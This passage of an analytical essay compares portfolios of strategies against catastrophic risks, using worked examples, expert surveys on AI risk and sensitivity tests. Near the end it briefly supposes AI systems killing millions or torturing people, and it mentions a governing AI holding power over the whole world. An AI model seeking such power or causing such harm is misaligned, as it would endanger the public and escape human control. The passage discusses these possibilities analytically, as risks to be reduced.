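| S4 | 1 | Multiplies C by 0.2 | 14.2% | 0.8 |
| S5 | 100 | Removes A, multiplies B and C by 1.5 | 7.5% | 0.075 |

S5 resembles the ban on electrical devices. It removes the largest risk, but it makes the other two worse and costs far more than all the other strategies combined. No single strategy dominates S5, because it leaves less risk than any other strategy alone. S2 and S3 together dominate it, because they leave a risk of 6.6% at a cost of 5 units. Before accepting an expensive strategy, we should therefore compare it with combinations of cheaper ones.

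With a budget of 5 units, we can first try Barrett's shortcut of choosing strategies one at a time and recalculating the ratio of effect to cost after each choice.

1. S1 has the best ratio, at 3 points per unit. It lowers A from 10% to 7%.
2. S2 would now remove 4.2 points instead of 6, because less of A is left. That is 1.4 points per unit, just ahead of S3 at 1.35, so we take S2, which lowers A to 2.8%.
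3. One unit remains, and S4 is the only strategy we can still afford. It lowers C to 0.2%.

The total risk is then 2.8% + 4% + 0.2%, or 7.0%.

The other way is to check every set we can afford. The best one is S2 and S3, which lower A to 3.6% and B to 2%. With C still at 1%, the total is 6.6%.

The step-by-step method goes wrong at the start. S1 removes 3 points by itself, but only 1.2 once S2 is in place. With S2 in place, S1 and S4 together remove 2 points, while S3 would remove 2.4 for the same money. To correct the mistake, we would have to replace both S1 and S4 with S3, because every exchange of one strategy for another either exceeds the budget or leaves more risk.

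The best set at each budget shows how unlike a ranked list the answer can be:

| Budget | Best set | Total risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S1 | 12.0% |
| 2 | S1, S4 | 11.2% |
| 3 | S2 | 9.0% |
| 4 | S1, S2 | 7.8% |
| 5 | S2, S3 | 6.6% |
| 6 | S1, S2, S3 | 5.5% |
| 7 | S1, S2, S3, S4 | 4.7% |

Here S1 belongs in the best set at 2 units, drops out at 3, returns at 4 and drops out again at 5. Working down a ranked list could not produce this pattern, because a bigger budget would only add strategies. In *Cost vs Risk in Defense Portfolios*, Savage and Fahringer criticise the use of ranked lists in military planning, where people often rank what they want and buy from the top until the money is gone. The order of spending matters too. A funder who has already paid for S1 and S2 can only add S4 when a fifth unit arrives, and ends up at 7.0%.

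We still need a spending ceiling. The four cheaper strategies together bring the risk down to 4.7% for 7 units. To meet a target of 4%, we would have to choose S3, S4 and S5, which bring the risk down to 3.3% for 103 units. The further reduction of 1.4 percentage points would cost an extra 96 units, or about 68 units per point.

Keisler and Linkov, in *Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, list simple addition among the simplified assumptions in traditional methods. It does little harm in this example. If the risks are independent, the exact totals are 6.5% for S2 and S3 and 6.9% for the step-by-step set, so the order is the same as with simple addition.

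### Checking every set

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) points out that N strategies form 2ᴺ possible sets. Five strategies form 32. The 17 proposals on the Global Priorities Project's shortlist would form 131,072, which a computer can check almost instantly. Its original 107 proposals would form about 1.6 × 10³², which is too many to check, so screening has to come first.

Estimating how the strategies affect each other is usually harder than the computation. An analyst who considers them two at a time has 136 pairs to examine for 17 strategies and 5,671 for 107. Most pairs probably don't interact. An asteroid telescope and a vaccine factory, for example, both need funding but hardly affect each other's results. It makes sense to start with strategies that act on the same step, need the same people or depend on the same political agreement.

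Martin and Pindyck prove two rules that narrow the search for the best set of projects in their model. A project whose benefit doesn't exceed its cost never belongs in the best set. If a project does belong, so does any other project with a higher benefit and a lower cost. These rules are safe to use only when projects don't depend on each other, because a project that is worthless alone may be valuable when combined with another.

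### Overlaps

S1 and S2 both act on risk A. We multiplied their effects, which assumes that S1 still removes 30% of whatever risk S2 leaves. This is reasonable if they act on different steps, such as when S1 makes it harder to obtain a pathogen and S2 slows the spread of the disease. It would be wrong if both were rules requiring DNA suppliers to check the same orders.

With a budget of 4, the best set appeared to be S1 and S2, which left a risk of 7.8%. If S1 adds nothing to S2, that set leaves 9.0%, and the best choice becomes S2 and S4, which leaves 8.2%. S4 is the weakest of the four cheaper strategies, but it reduces a risk that the other three leave unchanged.

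Partial overlap is more common than complete overlap, and we can calculate how much overlap would change the choice. Once S2 has lowered A to 4%, S1 has to remove at least 0.8 points, a fifth of what remains, to match S4. The analyst therefore only needs to know whether S1 would still cut A by more than a fifth.

Overlap can also make the step-by-step method much worse. With a budget of 5, we would again start with S1. If S1 overlaps completely with S2, adding S2 would remove only 3 more points for its 3 units, so we would take S3 next. The remaining 2 units would be too few for S2, so we would finish with S1, S3 and S4 at 8.5%, with 1 unit unspent. The best set would still be S2 and S3, at 6.6%.

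Strategies can overlap in a less obvious way if they succeed or fail together. Suppose we can afford two of three strategies, and any one of them would remove a certain risk if it worked. Two of them each have a 60% chance of working, but both depend on the same treaty, so either both work or neither does. The third has a 50% chance and doesn't depend on the treaty. If we rank them by their chances, we choose the first two and have a 60% chance of removing the risk. If we choose one of those and the third, we have an 80% chance:

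1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8

Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues that the priority scores used in homeland security, environmental management, computer security and business ignore correlations between the effects of different strategies. As a result, they generally recommend worse sets of strategies than portfolio methods, which evaluate the combination as a whole. The same criticism applies to the weighted scores that charities use, which are useful for shortening a list but not for making the final selection from it.

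### Pairs, conflicts and shared benefits

Some strategies are worth more together than separately. An early-warning network for new diseases achieves little unless someone can respond, for example with a factory that can quickly make vaccines, and the factory achieves little if the warning comes too late. Suppose the network costs 1 unit and multiplies a 4% risk by 0.95, the factory costs 2 units and multiplies the risk by 0.9, and the two together multiply it by 0.5. Alone, each would remove 0.2 percentage points of risk per unit of cost, while the pair would remove 0.67. An analyst who considered one strategy at a time would reject both in favor of anything that removed 0.3 points per unit. The simplest solution is to list the pair as an additional strategy with its own cost and effect.

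An analyst who assesses one risk at a time will also undervalue S3. An agency responsible only for risk A would credit it with 0.5 points per unit, far below S1 and S2, and an agency responsible only for B would credit it with 1. Yet S3 belongs in the best set at every budget from 5 to 7 units. Martin and Pindyck account for shared benefits by redefining the risks. If one policy would prevent both nuclear and biological terrorism, they treat the two as a single catastrophe whose frequency is the sum of the two frequencies. At their rough figure of 4% a year for each, the policy would compete for funds as a defence against a danger of 8% a year.

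Other strategies conflict. Turchin gives the example of climate policy, where fertilising the ocean to absorb carbon might be easier than getting many countries to cut emissions. But if governments openly adopted ocean fertilisation as a backup, they would discourage the cuts. Turchin thinks this is why discussion of geoengineering is unpopular.

If two strategies are incompatible, we remove every set that contains both. For example, if S2 and S3 were incompatible, the best choice for 5 units would be S1, S2 and S4 at 7.0%. If one strategy only weakens the other, we keep the set and reduce its effect. For example, if geoengineering delayed emission cuts by ten years, the pair could still be better than either alone.

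### Costs that interact

Very expensive strategies affect each other even if they act on unrelated risks, because paying for one leaves people poorer and makes paying for the next more painful. Martin and Pindyck measure benefits and costs as shares of everything society consumes. In their simplest example, two disasters are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption then. Under a standard assumption about how people value income, society would give up 40% of its consumption to prevent one of them, but only 60% to prevent both.

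If preventing each disaster costs 35%, both projects pass a cost-benefit test. But once society has agreed to prevent the first, preventing the second is worth only

(0.60 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.33

of the consumption that remains. This is less than the 35% it costs, so society should prevent one disaster and accept the other.

In their full model, the best set S of disasters to prevent is the one that maximises

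V = (1 + sum of Bᵢ in S) ÷ (product of (1 + Kᵢ) in S)

where Bᵢ is the benefit of preventing disaster i and Kᵢ is the cost, both converted into changes in welfare. Benefits add up, but costs multiply. One of their examples has a large disaster, with B = 1 and K = 0.5, and two smaller ones, each with B = 0.6 and K = 0.25.

| Disasters prevented | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| The large one | 1.33 |
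| The large one and one smaller one | 1.39 |
| All three | 1.37 |
| Both smaller ones | 1.41 |

If we chose one disaster at a time, we would prevent the large one first, then a smaller one, and stop there because preventing the third would make society worse off. The best choice is to prevent only the two smaller disasters, even though the large one would be the best single disaster to prevent.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the model to seven disasters: a very deadly virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism, biological terrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. In their main calculation, preventing climate catastrophe is worth 4.8% of consumption and costs 4%, yet the best set leaves it out, along with preventing earthquakes. A strategy can therefore pass its own cost-benefit test and still not belong in the best set. If people dislike large losses more strongly, the best set includes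 preventing climate catastrophe but not biological terrorism, storms or earthquakes. The estimates are speculative and mainly illustrate the method, so they are no reason to neglect the climate.

The effect is strong here because preventing all seven disasters would permanently cost about 16% of consumption. We can still judge small projects separately as long as there are not too many. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.14% of American output a year, so it would hardly change what else the country could afford. A worldwide halt to AI and a very rapid cut in emissions might each cost so much that we would have to judge them together.

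Other dangers can also raise the value of prevention if people survive them, or lower it if nobody does. In the two-disaster example, society would give up 33% of its consumption to prevent a disaster if it were the only one coming, and 40% if a second were coming too, because the second would leave people poorer and more in need of what the first would take away. But if there is a 20% chance that something else will kill everyone, preventing an extinction is worth a fifth less, because in a fifth of cases nobody survives to benefit.

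### One plan, several plans or a combination

Turchin describes three general approaches: committing fully to one plan, working on many plans at once, or combining plans that help each other. In his view, committing to one plan makes sense if it is expected to do more good than all the others together. His example is Yudkowsky's former view that a beneficial superintelligence would solve every other problem. Working on many plans makes sense if they are about equally good and independent, and different people can carry them out with their own money.

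Asking where the next unit of money would do the most good is a better test than comparing a plan with all the others together, because even an excellent plan may have little use for more money. For example, Turchin guesses that prevention has a 10% chance of success and refuges 1%. If the two are independent, adding refuges raises the total chance from 10% to 10.9%. Refuges therefore deserve the money only if spending it on prevention would add less than 0.9 percentage points. That could easily be the case if prevention already had plenty of funding, but probably not if it were just starting.

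The best choice also depends on the size of the budget. With 3 units in our example, it is best to spend everything on S2. Buying S1 and S3 would spread the money over two risks but leave a risk of 9.3%, compared with 9.0% for S2. With 5 units or more, it is better to cover two risks. Spending everything on one strategy is most attractive when strategies have no effect until they are fully funded, and least attractive when a small amount spent on each strategy already reduces risk a lot.

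Turchin's example of the third approach is Elon Musk, whose plans in 2018 included AI research, brain implants, electric cars, solar energy and a colony on Mars. The plans shared money and technology, which reduced their total cost but doesn't show that they formed the best set against catastrophe. A rocket business that pays for a Mars colony makes the colony cheaper, but it doesn't make the colony protect us from more dangers, and Turchin thinks the colony would be expensive, fragile and useful against very few risks. Plans help each other more when one makes another more effective, as the early-warning network does for the vaccine factory.

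Plans may also help each other at first and conflict later. Research, public education and fundraising for different plans can usually go on side by side. According to Turchin, plans conflict when they need power over the whole world, because a stronger United Nations, a group of powerful countries and a governing AI could not all hold it. Their supporters might start a war over it. A donor can therefore reasonably fund early work on several such plans, but should know in advance when they will conflict.

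When many people choose strategies separately, nobody designs the combination that results. Suppose one foundation has 3 units and another has 2. If each chooses the best set for its own budget, the first takes S2 and the second takes S1 and S4, which together leave 7.0%. The second foundation's choice would be right if it were the only funder, but if it had asked what the first was funding, it could have taken S3 instead, leaving 6.6%.

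### How people divide money between existential risks

People make most decisions of this kind by judgement rather than a complete search, so the quality of their judgement matters. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) tested this judgement in 2,072 American adults. Each participant played the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk and divided $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, aiming to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen.

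For each disaster i, participants learned its probability and how much the whole budget would reduce it. The chance of surviving everything is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

where sᵢ is the chance of surviving disaster i without any spending, aᵢ is the increase in that chance if it receives the whole budget, and vᵢ is the share it actually receives. Money helps more when a is high. It also helps more when s is *low*, because the chances multiply. If we have a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%. The first change more than doubles our overall chance, while the second only doubles it.

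Elga and colleagues prove that the best division depends only on the ratio s/a for each disaster. We spend on the disaster with the lowest ratio first. The spending raises its ratio, and when it reaches the next-lowest one, we split further money equally between the two, and so on until the budget is gone. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Disaster | Survival without spending (s) | Gain from the whole budget (a) | Ratio s/a | Best share of the budget |
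|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0% |

This division gives a 17.3% chance of surviving all three disasters, compared with 14.4% for an equal split. Spending is most effective against disaster 2, but spending everything on it would give only an 11.4% chance.

The experiments used 120 problems of this kind, and each participant solved six. In the first experiment, the 783 people who passed a check of their attention and understanding of the task spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with *entropy*, which is 0 if all the money goes to one project and about 1.10 if it is split equally among three. Participants averaged 1.03, while the best divisions averaged 0.83, which is roughly like splitting the money equally among 2.8 projects instead of 2.3.

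Participants also paid too little attention to how dangerous each disaster was, and didn't give nearly enough extra money to the worst ones. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their choices, with one weight for the chance of survival and another for how well money works. The weight on survival was 0.97, but matching the best divisions required 3.63. The weight on how well money works was much closer, at 2.39 instead of 2.98, so people mostly noticed which projects gave good value.

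The presentation may have confused participants, so a second experiment tried two others. One showed the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. The other also showed the number by which spending the whole budget would multiply that chance, so participants had much less arithmetic to do. Neither version improved the choices, and the weight on survival fell to 0.34 and 0.40. The multiplying numbers seem to have made the task harder, because 59% of the participants who saw them failed the check, compared with about a third in the other versions.

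These errors matter most when the risks are enormous. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that one of the study's sample problems has disasters with probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leave a chance of survival below 0.1%. If every risk is at most about 10%, we can add up the reductions and still be nearly right. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. If we have a 90% chance of surviving one disaster and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first is worth 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80%, it is worth about 24% more. For the 10%, 4% and 1% risks in our example, mistakes about overlap matter much more than forgetting to multiply.

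People may still misjudge small risks for other reasons. In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds, each with an "extinction" probability of 2.5%, 5% or 10%. If they went extinct, they lost their whole bonus and could earn nothing more, but they could pay to halve the probability in a round as many times as they wanted. They spent too much on the smaller risks and too little on the larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy. This experiment is about how much to spend on one risk at a time, but the mistake is similar, and the probabilities are much closer to those experts give for real catastrophes.

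Neither result shows that governments or foundations make the same mistakes. Elga and colleagues want to repeat their study with policymakers, and they admit that their problems assume each dollar achieves as much as the last. Returns usually diminish, so dividing money fairly evenly is often better than it was in the experiment. The participants may have applied a sensible habit from ordinary life to a problem where it didn't fit.

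### Showing whole allocations

Elga and colleagues conclude that advisers should stop asking decision makers to compare projects one by one. Shoppers can compare groceries by price per ounce, but the value of a project against extinction depends on what else we fund and how dangerous the other risks are. Advisers could instead present several complete ways of dividing the budget, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so that decision makers would have no ratios to combine.

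In our example, a minister with 5 units might see a total of 7.0% for S1, S2 and S4, and 6.6% for S2 and S3. Anyone who saw only these totals would choose the second set. The same minister would probably start with S1 if shown the five strategies with their separate ratios instead.

The researchers didn't test this proposal, and their other presentations failed, which is a reason for caution. The proposal also moves much of the judgement to whoever calculates the totals. A minister who sees only two options can't tell whether the adviser left out a better third one or treated two overlapping strategies as independent. Advisers should show the best set at several budgets and list the overlaps they assumed. They should also show the best set without their own favourite strategy, so the minister can see how much that strategy adds.

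## Checking the choice when the estimates are uncertain

A minister who learns that one set of strategies leaves a total risk of 6.6% and another leaves 7.0% should ask how much to trust the difference. Some estimates come from counting past events, such as asteroid impacts. Others come from models, such as the forecasts of harvests without electricity. But most catastrophes have no record of similar events, so analysts have to ask experts for their judgement, and the answers depend on which experts they ask and how they word the question.

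### A survey of 272 AI experts

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts answered most questions only for the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

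For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. They expected pragmatic mitigations to lower the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, but still gave each risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

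| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Proportional cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

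The chance of catastrophe tended to fall furthest for the risks that started highest. The experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or believed that work on them had already begun. Higher ratings also have more room to fall. Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate these explanations. Room to fall is probably not the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics started about 5 points below dangerous capabilities and fell by as much.

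We can't treat these reductions as estimates of any particular strategy's effectiveness. The survey described the pragmatic measures in only one sentence, so one expert may have imagined stricter laws while another imagined better testing.

In this survey, "catastrophe" includes any event that kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. Shulman and Thornley used an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States 160 times that amount. The survey's probabilities would therefore be far too high for a calculation about the collapse of civilisation.

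We also can't combine the 24 risks into one total probability, because the survey didn't ask how they are related. If each had exactly a 5% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. If the same few events caused all of them, it could be as low as 5%.

Even the order of the risks is uncertain. The five most severe were practically tied, with average ratings between 3.44 and 3.49. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI came 8th, although it had ranked 20th for severity.

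The experts may also have been too pessimistic. Some had volunteered for the survey, and people who study a danger often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than successful forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues report that the results broadly agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but that still allows a tenfold difference. Anyone using these probabilities should check whether the same strategy would still be best if the estimates were a tenth as high.

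### An earlier survey of safety measures

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey about effectiveness, from August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models. Of the 303 experts approached, 76 completed the survey. They judged whether each of 27 measures by AI developers would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm.

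Three measures did best overall. Depending on the risk, 70–91% of the experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective, 70–86% said the same of risk assessments before a model's release, and 62–87% said so of independent audits before release.

These percentages show how many experts expected a benefit, not how large they expected it to be. A measure that every expert expected to reduce a risk slightly could score higher than one that half of them expected to eliminate it.

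The experts in the survey also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This makes the measures easier to compare in principle, but it leaves out enforcement, and the survey did not cover cost either. At least 91% of the experts accepted each measure as feasible, but only in the sense that the science and technology were ready. People from industry, who might know most about the practical difficulties, made up only 8% of the sample.

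Differences in enforcement can easily reverse a ranking of measures. Suppose one measure would cut a 10% risk to 5% and another would cut it to 7%, if they worked as intended. If the first has a 40% chance of working and the second has a 90% chance, and a measure that fails leaves the risk at 10%, the expected risk is 8.0% with the first and 7.3% with the second. We can't tell from the survey's high rating for audits how well outside auditors will work under the voluntary accord of September 2026.

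Each expert also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together. Nearly two-thirds included independent audits. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher in these combinations than it did alone, while access for outside researchers ranked lower. Access may have ranked lower because researchers and auditors would find many of the same faults, though Uuk and colleagues caution that some experts may have answered such a long survey inconsistently.

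### Finding where the ranking changes

We often don't need an exact estimate to choose a strategy. It may be enough to know how wrong the estimate would have to be for another strategy to be better.

In this example with invented figures, a vaccine programme and a project to protect the electricity grid cost the same, and we can afford only one. We estimate a 4% chance of a severe pandemic, which the vaccines would cut by 25%, and a 2% chance of a solar storm that destroys the grid, which the protection would cut by 30%. The vaccines therefore remove 1 percentage point of risk and the grid project removes 0.6. We can change one estimate at a time until the two reductions are equal.

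| Estimate | Best guess | Plausible range | Ranking changes at | Within the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the pandemic | 4% | 3–6% | 2.4% | No |
| Cut from the vaccines | 25% | 10–40% | 15% | Yes |
| Chance of the solar storm | 2% | 1–3% | 3.3% | No |
| Cut from grid protection | 30% | 20–40% | 50% | No |

Only an error in the estimated effect of the vaccines could change the choice by itself, but several smaller errors could change it together. If the chance of a pandemic were 3% and the vaccines cut it by 18%, they would remove only 0.54 percentage points, and the grid project would be better, although neither error would be enough alone. Analysts should therefore also vary the estimates together, especially when one person supplied several of them and may have been too optimistic about them all.

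The table also shows what to find out next. Suppose that the vaccines are equally likely to cut the risk by 10% or by 40%. If we choose them without knowing which, they remove 1 point on average. If a study could tell us in advance, we would choose the vaccines when they removed 1.6 points and the grid project when they removed only 0.4. The average would then be

(1.6 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.1

so the study would be worth 0.1 points. If we were willing to pay $10 billion per point, we could justify spending up to $1 billion on it, or less if it might give the wrong answer. A study that narrowed down the chance of a solar storm within its plausible range would be worth nothing for this decision unless we also learned something else, because no result would change what we did.

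Sometimes the disagreement is about how the world works rather than about one number. We can then calculate how well each strategy would do under each model.

| Strategy | Points removed if model 1 is right | If model 2 is right | If model 3 is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.07 |
| V | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.00 |
| W | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.67 |

U has the highest average if the three models are equally likely, but that average depends almost entirely on U's result under model 1. If we gave model 1 a probability below about 0.32 and divided the rest equally, V would have a higher average than U. V isn't the best choice under any one model, but it is sensible for somebody who can't say which model is right. But if we were 80% confident in model 1, choosing V to be safe would give up nearly half of what U could achieve.

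Looking only at the worst case can also mislead us, because anyone can add a more frightening model. If we include a model in which any working computer eventually destroys humanity, the strategy with the best worst case might be to ban all electrical devices. We should include a model only if there is some evidence for it, and still apply the spending ceiling and the hard constraints.

### AI safety or preparing for a loss of industry

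A published comparison of AI safety with preparation for a loss of industry illustrates these tests. An extreme solar storm, several electromagnetic pulses or a coordinated cyberattack could cause such a loss by cutting off electricity over much of the world. The researchers considered spending roughly $30 million to $50 million on preparations, including shortwave radios with backup power, tested instructions for farming with hand tools and animals, and government plans for moving people closer to food. With about 4,000 radio receivers, 80% of the world's population could reach one within a day without motor vehicles.

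The researchers built two models of the preparations. The first relied largely on one researcher's estimates and a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Another researcher supplied the estimates for the second model.

| Average estimate | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of losing nearly all industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
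| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost if this happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the package would prevent | 40% | 3% |

Multiplying the three figures in each column gives a rough yearly benefit that is about 100 times as large in the first model as in the second. The models differ most on how well the package would work. Researchers could partly settle this by giving ordinary people the farming instructions and seeing whether they can follow them.

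Each model then estimated the chance that a dollar spent on the package would do more good than a further dollar spent on AI safety after the world had spent $3 billion on it.

| Dollar spent on the package | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | Over 99% | 99% |
| The average dollar | 95% | 76% |
| The last dollar | 88% | 50% |

The models give similar estimates for the first dollars spent and diverge only for the last, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest steps, such as collecting toolmaking instructions and giving them to governments and radio owners. We can then use what we learn to decide whether to fund the remaining steps.

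An option can be likely to do more good than another and still have a lower expected benefit. In the second model, the average dollar has a 76% chance of doing more good than AI safety, but its expected benefit is only a fifth as large. This can happen when one option has a small chance of doing enormous good. For example, if AI safety had a 90% chance of doing 1 unit of good and a 10% chance of doing 100, its average would be 10.9 units. A project that always did 2 units would do more good nine times out of ten, yet its average would be less than a fifth of AI safety's. A donor who wants the highest expected benefit and accepts the second model should therefore fund the first steps of the package, then switch to AI safety.

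To test the result for the next dollar, the researchers moved the most important estimates for the package to the pessimistic ends of their ranges. They had to change seven estimates in the first model, or four in the second, before AI safety came out ahead. This makes it less likely that errors in those estimates would reverse the result, but they did not vary the estimates for AI safety in the same way.

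They also warn that their percentages leave out uncertainty about the models themselves, so the true confidence is probably lower. We can get a rough idea of how much lower. If there is a 30% chance that a model is so badly wrong that its answer is no better than a coin toss, a confidence of 99% falls to

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

Two assumptions matter especially. One is that returns diminish in proportion to the money already spent, which makes the next dollar for the package about 300 times as valuable as the final one. The other is that the world has spent $3 billion on AI safety. If it had spent only $300 million and the same rule applied there, another dollar for AI safety would be worth ten times as much as the comparison assumed. In the second model, the next dollar for the package would then do only twice as much expected good as a dollar for AI safety, instead of 20 times as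 much.

A reader of the comparison suggested that a loss of industry might help humanity in the long run, because it would set back AI development more than it would set back AI safety research. One of the researchers replied that people would face asteroids and supervolcanoes for longer without industry, and that most safety research would stop too. If the reader were right, the package could do harm by helping industry recover. Changing the estimates in the table would not reveal this, because both models are built on the assumption that losing industry is bad. Researchers can best find such assumptions by asking people who reject them.

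### Narrow values and weak methods

Cremer and Kemp doubt whether the field can produce trustworthy estimates while it relies on what they call the *techno-utopian approach*, which combines the beliefs that humanity should use technology to move beyond its biological limits, that we should maximise total wellbeing, and that the distant future matters most. An early definition of existential catastrophe based on these ideas includes a society that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. As evidence that such views are unusual, Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

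They concede that an unusual moral view may still be correct, and that extinction is bad according to most theories of value. Their objection is therefore weaker against asteroid defence than against a strategy that sacrifices people today for a particular vision of the future. A spending ceiling based on people now alive also does not depend on the most controversial of the three beliefs.

We can vary how bad we consider each outcome, just as we vary its probability. In the earlier surveillance example, monitoring everyone lowered the risk of a technological catastrophe by 4 points and raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by 3, so it did more harm than good if we think the dictatorship would be more than a third worse than the catastrophe. A report that gives this threshold lets readers apply their own values.

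Cremer and Kemp's other complaint is that the field studies dangers one at a time and pays too little attention to how they interact with a vulnerable society. For example, a moderate volcanic eruption might cause a catastrophe if it damaged infrastructure that many countries depend on. They also distrust precise-looking probabilities that rest on little more than one person's judgement. Causal chains that include shared causes partly address the complaint about interactions, but a simple chain can't show how a society changes as a disaster unfolds. More complex models can, although they need more estimates and are harder for outsiders to check. It is reasonable to start with a simple chain and add interactions that could plausibly change the choice.

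They also warn that governments may use the fear of extinction to seize emergency powers, a collateral risk that analysts may overlook when they study only the danger. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. This is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting that an emergency requires such powers, though it doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths.

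Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is a democratic process in which groups of ordinary citizens would discuss proposed policies, and the people who would bear the risks would have to approve them. They argue that groups with varied ways of thinking make better decisions, and that voters are unlikely to accept policies that could kill many of them. This process seems most useful for deciding which harms count, how much to spend and which liberties to protect, though a vote cannot override a hard constraint. An assembly has no special knowledge of how often a vaccine will fail, and people in other countries or future generations may have no vote.

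### Could safety measures make the eventual harm worse?

Even if the estimates are sound, a measure that prevents small accidents might lead to a larger one. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask us to imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so it would be kinder to refuse. They argue that AI safety may be like the chalk:

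1. A serious AI failure will happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

The premises imply that we should not provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise is false.

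An optimist would reject the first premise, because safety may improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and equipment and gets much harder to improve as it nears perfection, while causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety usually stayed ahead of the danger, one brief lapse could be disastrous.

The first premise matters because a small chance of avoiding failure may not be enough. Suppose that an AI failure today would kill 1 million people, and that a safety measure would delay it until AI could kill 4 million. The measure adds 3 million deaths if failure is still certain, but saves lives on average if it reduces the chance of ever having a failure to below 25%. In general, the chance of failure has to fall by a larger factor than the harm grows. This is harder to achieve if AI's power to do harm has no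 limit than if it levels off.

Another reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if safety measures make one climb worse, they will make every later climb worse too. This assumes the climber keeps climbing, and they admit they have no decisive answer to someone who thinks a serious fall would end all climbing. They also define a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, but developers can learn from much smaller incidents. For example, OpenAI paused part of its training after the Hugging Face break-in.

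We can also reduce the damage when a failure happens. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough against the most powerful systems, but they accept that some measures both prevent failures and limit the harm. They compare these measures to handles in the rock that make the climb safer and give the climber something to grab as she falls. Such handles could be worth having even if they let her climb higher.

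Their argument is weaker if the worst possible result is extinction. Once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing higher can't make the fall any worse, and the chalk at least gives her more time. They reply that the harm from AI may have no such limit, since AI could torture people instead of killing them. This is possible, but their conclusion then depends on a much more speculative danger.

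The argument also doesn't apply equally to every safety measure. A cap on AI chips limits how powerful AI systems become, so it doesn't fit the third premise. Cappelen and colleagues themselves mention restrictions on hardware and bans on some research as possible consequences of their view. The third premise is most plausible for measures that make a powerful system reliable enough to sell, because the income can pay for a more powerful successor. Analysts estimating the effect of such a measure should include the more powerful systems that developers will build because of it.
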